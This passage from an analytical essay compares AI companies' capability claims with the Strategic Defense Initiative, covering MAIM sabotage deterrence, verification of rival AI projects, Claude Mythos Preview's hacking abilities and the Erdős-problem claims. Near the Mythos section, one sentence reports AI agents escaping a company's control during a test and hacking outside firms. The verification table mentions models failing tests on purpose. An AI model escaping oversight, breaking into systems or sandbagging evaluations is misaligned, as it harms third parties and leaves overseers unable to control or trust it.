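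- The site had a set of 19 ruby lasers of five watts each and a carbon dioxide laser of 20 kilowatts. Only one or two kilowatts of the larger laser's output reached the device that aimed the beam.
- The hosts said the lasers were for research on laser radar, which locates an object by bouncing light off it. The lasers tracked aircraft up to 70 kilometres away, but only aircraft fitted with special reflectors. Attempts to follow a satellite continuously had failed.
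- The control computer used 1960s technology and punched cards. The mirrors had no cooling, and the optics couldn't correct for distortion by the atmosphere.
- A large underground room nearby stood unfinished and empty. The hosts said that workers had built it around 1970 for a powerful laser driven by explosions, a project abandoned early on.

The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite in orbit. The Pentagon watched their videotape and said its estimate had not changed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The Pentagon was seeking $94.5 million that year for American anti-satellite work under SDI, and cited the Soviet capability as a justification. Gaffney, the former official who later defended the Homing Overlay test, said the visitors had been duped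 by the Soviets and had seen only part of a much larger programme.

The visitors had the better case about the lasers they saw. They recorded a five-megawatt electricity supply for the entire complex, and the carbon dioxide laser turned about 5 percent of the energy it used into light. At that efficiency, a laser using the whole supply could have produced only about 250 kilowatts continuously, which is roughly 12 times the carbon dioxide laser's actual power rather than 1,000 times. A laser powered by chemical reactions or explosives would have needed less electricity, but the visitors found no sign of a working one.

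The visitors could not show that the Soviet Union had no such laser anywhere. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, points out that the visit took place two years after it was first proposed, so the Soviets had time to remove anything they wanted to hide. That objection is harder to answer than his example of Polyus, which he describes as a one-megawatt laser launched in 1987. The example is weak because Polyus was the Skif spacecraft, which Podvig found was little more than a mock-up when it flew.

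An article in Physics Today (1989) described the empty structures at Sary Shagan as leftovers from earlier work on beam weapons. This suggests that the Pentagon may have misjudged the site without inventing anything, since satellite photographs of a building don't show whether the project inside has been abandoned.

The Soviet government allowed the visit because it gained from looking weak. The Pentagon had no similar reason to open its records of interceptor tests, since an inspection could only have confirmed its claims or embarrassed it. Exaggeration created a demand for verification in this case, but the demand came from the Pentagon's critics at home, and the Pentagon didn't accept the result.

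### Bluffing under a threat of sabotage

A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI could have worse consequences than an unnecessary budget request. In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to superintelligence, and they think the threat of sabotage could deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying a data centre.

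Such a policy would make a successful bluff dangerous for the bluffer. Suppose a state would attack if it thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. It now puts the chance at 20 percent. With the figures used earlier for Bayes' rule, a bare claim would raise its estimate to 27 percent and a demonstration would raise it to 53 percent. The state would attack after the demonstration but not after the claim, even if the developer had staged the demonstration for investors.

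A foreign government might also treat a company's boast as a statement about national power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research finding that Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as an extension of the American state's capabilities. Patell and Guest warn that fear of American AI could lead to a preventive attack even if the feared capability turned out to be impossible. They suggest that the United States try to show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but acknowledge that such promises are hard to believe, because a much stronger United States might no longer care about the consequences of breaking them.

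Critics of MAIM doubt that states could monitor each other's AI progress well enough to make it work. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm and needed no extra chips. Spying to find out more could raise tensions, since an agent who can observe a rival's model may also be able to steal it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments could each think the balance of power favoured them.

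Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They want states to start with mild sabotage, so that a mistake does less damage and the other side has a chance to respond. They also argue that states won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one.

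Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would misjudge each other anyway, but a government that has prepared to attack based on its estimates will do more harm when they are wrong. A state threatened with attack can protect itself either by admitting inspectors or by hiding its project better. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on data centres being too large and hot to hide easily, which is a fair assumption for the largest projects today but may not remain true.

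Another dispute is about what would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated threshold and that the proposal doesn't yet meet the conditions for stability. Hendrycks and Khoja name one threshold, AI that carries out AI research entirely by itself, though they think some ambiguity is useful. Under that threshold, exaggerating claims about automated research would be especially risky. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, for example, would interest a foreign military as well as Congress.

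### What states could check about each other's AI

States can already check some facts about AI from a distance, while others would require cooperation or new technology.

| Question | Possible check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does the other state have? | Sales records, and chips that can confirm their location | Smuggled chips, and older ones that can't report where they are |
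| How large are its data centres? | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | What the computers are doing |
| Is it running a very large training job? | Inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centre | Progress from better methods that need less computing power |
| What can a particular model do? | A test using tasks chosen by the other state | Whether the model failed on purpose, and whether a stronger one exists |

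Satellite images and tests of released models can already be used for verification. Checks on chip locations and training runs are at an early stage, though Hendrycks and Khoja consider the research promising. No available method could show that a state has no secret model. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching it being cut up, but they cannot confirm in the same way that a model is gone, because a copy may survive on a disk.

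Testing a named model is the best way to settle a disputed claim, because the developer can allow it without revealing its training methods. Inspecting a data centre is riskier because inspectors might learn how to copy the work or attack the building. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the first agreements between rival states will cover what each can observe from outside, such as the size of data centres, much as the interwar agreement covered only large warships.

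### Why delay matters

At a conference in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did too. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quoted this exchange in a July paper that models two firms, each deciding when to stop. They found that the difficulty depends partly on how quickly each firm learns what the other has done. If this takes too long, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time, and both may race until a disaster happens.

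Faster detection doesn't always help. When each firm has only moderate trust in the other, a small improvement in detection speed can lead each to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes a stable choice again only if detection gets even faster.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied the delay between building an AI model and releasing it. They assume that firms can slow down or speed up at any time, that safety research advances at a steady rate, and that disaster is possible only when the most capable released AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can agree to advance no faster than safety research does. But if a new model stays hidden for a time *L*, a firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead before its rival responds.

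A worked example shows the effect. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate of 3. Safety advances at half the top speed of development, and disaster strikes at a rate of 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety. In the model's units, keeping the agreement is then worth 0.400 to each firm, and breaking it is worth

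0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*)

Breaking the agreement is worth only 0.345 to the firm with no delay, and 0.395 with a delay of 0.5. With a delay of 1 it is worth 0.410, which is enough for the firm to cheat. The agreement can survive only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these figures can't be used to work out how many months would be safe.

The likelihood of disaster also matters. Firms race even with a very short delay if disaster is unlikely enough, but they can cooperate despite a long delay if it is likely enough. They may still race however short the delay is, so early disclosure can make restraint possible but can't guarantee it.

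Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models. This would work between states only if China trusted an evaluator inside an American company and the United States trusted one inside a Chinese company.

Neither model includes lying, but a bluff could wreck an agreement like the one in the second. Each firm slows down only as long as its rival seems to, and races once it detects a breach. A company that falsely boasted to investors about a powerful unreleased AI system could therefore provoke a race without breaking the agreement. To calm its rival, it would have to prove that the system didn't exist, and inspections are worst at confirming that kind of claim.

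### The diplomacy of 2026

So far, people have demanded international checks on AI mostly because they fear that it works, rather than because they think companies have exaggerated what it can do. For example, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, published in July 2026, that asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

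Governments have moved in the same direction, but slowly. In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help during a false alarm, because a government that suspected the other of running a dangerous project could ask about it before acting. But a denial alone would be weak evidence, since a government that did have such a project could also deny it.

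President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Both sides were addressing what AI might do, and neither announced a way to check the other's compliance.

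Britain's proposal comes closest to dealing with doubtful claims. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham too said he was worried about real capability, in particular that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Independent checks could still expose exaggerations if the compact let evaluators choose their own tests, examine unreleased models and publish what they found. Britain has yet to persuade other governments to accept any of these terms.

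## Where the comparison with the Strategic Defense Initiative fails

Outsiders can already check many claims about AI without a treaty or an inspector's visit, whereas in the 1980s nobody outside the American programme could check claims about an interceptor that way. The comparison between AI and SDI rests on four assumptions, each of which is true of only some AI.

| Assumption | Where it fails for AI | Where it holds for AI |
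|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot test the system | Released models | Unreleased models and military systems |
| The maker controls the evidence | Mathematical proofs and outside tests | Internal test records, and how a model found a proof |
| The claimed ability is far off | Most claims about current models | Some forecasts |
| One government speaks for the programme | Competing companies | Military and secret state projects |

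SDI did not fit all four perfectly either. The shield was decades away, if anyone could build it at all, but the Army's 1984 claim that an interceptor had hit its target was about a test that had already taken place.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Anyone with an account can give a released model new tasks, and rivals do so immediately. Outsiders measured Llama 4 and Kimi K3 within about a week of release, while GAO reported on the Homing Overlay tests ten years after the last flight.

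Mathematical results are easier still to check, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A mathematician can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check whether each step follows from earlier ones. This check is equally reliable whether the proof came from a person, a model or a dishonest company. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result, but that is usually much less work than checking the argument.

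A correct proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made, how much a person guided it or whether it had seen someone else's solution. The company still controls most of the evidence on these points, as the Pentagon controlled its test records.

AI companies also compete for the same customers, so each gains when a rival's claim is shown to be false. SDI's contractors had less reason to expose one another, since they all depended on the same programme. But AI companies have little reason to dispute a claim that makes the whole industry look powerful, so outsiders can't count on them to correct it.

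### Where outsiders still depend on the maker

Military AI is probably the closest match to SDI. If a navy announces that its AI can find submarines, rivals can't check the claim, because they can't try the system or get the secret recordings the navy tested it on. Even an honest test may not show how the system would cope with an enemy trying to defeat it, just as no test of SDI's software could reproduce a full Soviet attack.

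Companies' forecasts also can't be tested at the time they make them. The economist Storm collected several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2024 Elon Musk expected his company's Grok model to be smarter than the smartest human, probably by 2025 or at least by 2026. Grok missed the earlier date. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. His statement is harder to check because it had no date and experts don't agree on a test for AGI.

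Pessimists can also misjudge the future. Storm thought the summer of 2025 had brought bad news for generative AI enthusiasts, but models improved greatly over the following year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic was describing an ability the model already had, but most people couldn't try the model, so the case falls between a released chatbot and a secret missile interceptor.

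CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software, along with up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

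Critics suspected that Anthropic's claims about Mythos were marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic accepted some of the results, but objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic hadn't made clear what role people had played. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that readers should treat every model release as advertising to customers and investors, though not as entirely false. It criticised the podcast host Rob Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims almost without question. Wiblin responded to similar criticism in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put the chance of overstatement at 50/50.

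Some outsiders did get access, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

About nine weeks after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting a known flaw, which means working out how to use it to crash or take control of a program. Anthropic had said both skills were much improved.

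The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some people had thought the two models were equally good because a few of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several other tests, which hid the difference between them.

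It was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching. May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline, so an older model could have produced that count if organisations had searched 3.6 times as much and results had risen in proportion.

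Reports from users seemed to conflict. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But the model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had.

Both reports can be right, because Mozilla compared the model with people, while curl's maintainer compared it with other AI tools, several of which had already searched the same code. A model can be better than most experts at finding flaws without being much better than its predecessors. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, both of which save people a lot of work.

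Anthropic was therefore right about a leap in exploiting flaws, but its claim of a leap in finding them went beyond the public evidence. Only people with access to Anthropic's private evidence can say whether the claim went beyond that too, which is what would make it an exaggeration.

The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer made the danger more credible. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's agents hacked four companies. These incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems as well as score highly on tests, but they don't measure how much Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models. China's GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, provided evidence that outsiders could examine,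 because anyone can download it.

Epoch AI's index could still overstate how well Mythos Preview would have done against new software. Mythos Preview had made some of its biggest gains on ExploitBench, and GPT-6 Astra later did far worse on recent flaws than on that test. Mythos Preview's lead over other models wouldn't necessarily change, because they may also have seen ExploitBench's older flaws in training.

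### Two claims about Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Bloom's website lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution.

In October 2025 OpenAI staff turned that label into a much bigger claim over a series of posts. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes the posts. One was a joke that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by discovering that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously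 unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom quickly explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions that the website had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", according to The Decoder, and Weil deleted the post. Weil was wrong about who had solved the problems. The mathematics in the existing solutions was not in dispute, so a proof checker could not have caught his mistake.

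The blunder was good evidence that OpenAI's executives didn't check their claims carefully enough, but much weaker evidence about what the company's next models could do. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, still took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

Seven months later OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid does better, giving about

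*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a fixed positive number. As *n* grows, *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is positive and doesn't shrink. Nine mathematicians then simplified the argument and gave an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. A gain that small would be impossible to notice with any number of points a person could draw, but the conjecture covered arbitrarily large numbers of points, so it was enough to prove Erdős wrong.

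A reader who had learned from October only to disbelieve OpenAI would have been wrong in May. That month the company published a proof that outside mathematicians had checked, which was far better evidence than the social media post it had offered in October. Alon, Bloom and colleagues wrote a shorter version that was easier to follow. Bloom's name on this paper should have carried particular weight with sceptics, because Bloom had corrected the false October claim.

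This is the difference between an unsupported claim and a passed independent test in the earlier Bayes' rule example. OpenAI's record was a good reason to wait for the proof, but once the proof had been checked, that record had almost no bearing on whether it was correct.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, shows how an expert can adjust his assessment of AI. In October 2025, he thought its most immediate use in mathematics was for tedious work such as literature searches. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Tao wrote that the work revealed a connection between two areas of mathematics that nobody had described before, and that this could matter well beyond the problem.

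Disbelief can also do harm. A mathematician who ignored the May result might have spent years trying to prove a false conjecture. A government that dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview might have left its computers unprotected. People who face such risks need to know in advance what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that computer scientists 20 years ago would have named two warning signs of dangerous AI, agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains of people who respond by choosing a new sign and forgetting that they ever doubted the old one. Writing down beforehand what evidence would be convincing makes that harder. It also protects against being carried away by an impressive announcement that doesn't provide that evidence.

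### What the critics get right

In September 2026, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the most prominent case for doubt in their MIT Technology Review column, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*. In its Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that companies exaggerated a series of hacking incidents and mathematical results, and that journalists repeated the companies' language. In their view, words like "superintelligence" make software sound powerful and distract attention from the companies responsible for it.

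According to InternetUA, the column also reports that some mathematicians who had been impressed by OpenAI's announcement about Astra later decided that its results were less original than they had seemed. Some accused the company of plagiarism and of breaking the norms of research. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, raised the possibility that somebody had used other people's work without proper credit.

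These complaints are serious, but none of them means that a theorem is false. GPT-5 deserved credit only for finding the October 2025 solutions, which already existed. The unit distance result was true and new, though Alon and colleagues write that the argument depends crucially on ideas that, at least in retrospect, belong to several earlier groups of mathematicians. New proofs by human mathematicians also often combine older methods in a way nobody had tried.

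Who deserves credit for a result can still affect how a competitor should interpret it. If a model reached a proof by itself from published work, a competitor learns that the model can do original research. The competitor learns much less about the model if the crucial idea came from a mathematician's unpublished notes, even though the theorem is just as true. Companies could settle many of these disputes by publishing the prompts, the model's sources and a record of what people contributed.

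Gebru and Bender also point out that AI is easier to improve at programming and mathematics because developers can check the answers automatically. This is a good reason not to assume that a model that proves theorems is equally good at diplomacy or running a company. The theorems are still impressive, though, and a model that writes working attacks is dangerous even if it has poor judgement about everything else.

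One lesson drawn from the Strategic Defense Initiative is that policymakers should listen to experts in the relevant field and not just to press releases. That advice would have worked in both Erdős cases, since mathematicians rejected the October claim and confirmed the May one. Policymakers would go wrong if they remembered only the warning about hype and stopped asking the experts.

### When a false claim soon becomes true

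Soviet scientists had years to assess SDI. In 1983 Velikhov's group thought even prototype beam weapons were about 17 years away. If new missiles and countermeasures took ten years to build, the Soviet Union could have waited about seven years before deciding whether it needed them.

AI leaves much less time to prepare than the Strategic Defense Initiative did. Suppose a company claims that its model can already do something that its models won't be able to do for another *e* months. Someone who needs *L* months to prepare should start immediately if *L* is at least *e*, even if they know the claim is false, provided that preparing is worth the money.

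For example, suppose a company claims its model has a hacking ability that is still four months away, and a hospital needs nine months to replace its vulnerable software. If the hospital starts at once, it will be exposed for five months after the ability becomes real, rather than the nine months it would face if it waited for proof that the ability exists. The company's claim is no use, however, to a customer who needs the ability now.

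Estimating *e* is the hard part. Recent progress is a reasonable guide in programming and mathematics, where models have improved quickly and outsiders can measure the improvement, but a poorer guide in work whose quality is hard to check. Some claims may also take far longer to come true than the people making them expect, as Musk's forecast for Grok did.

Later progress doesn't excuse the original exaggeration. Weil's post was false at the time, even though AI solved harder problems within months. An investor who paid for an ability in October would have had to wait for it, and by then a competitor might have had it too. If companies could defend any claim by saying it would soon be true, nobody could tell their forecasts from their results.

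Accurate corrections go out of date as well. Epoch AI's low FrontierMath score for the released o3 was right in April 2025, but anyone relying on it today would badly underestimate AI. The disappointing result on curl is likewise evidence about one model in the spring of 2026. A regulator that decides a model can't yet do something dangerous should record which version it tested and when, and test again with each major release.
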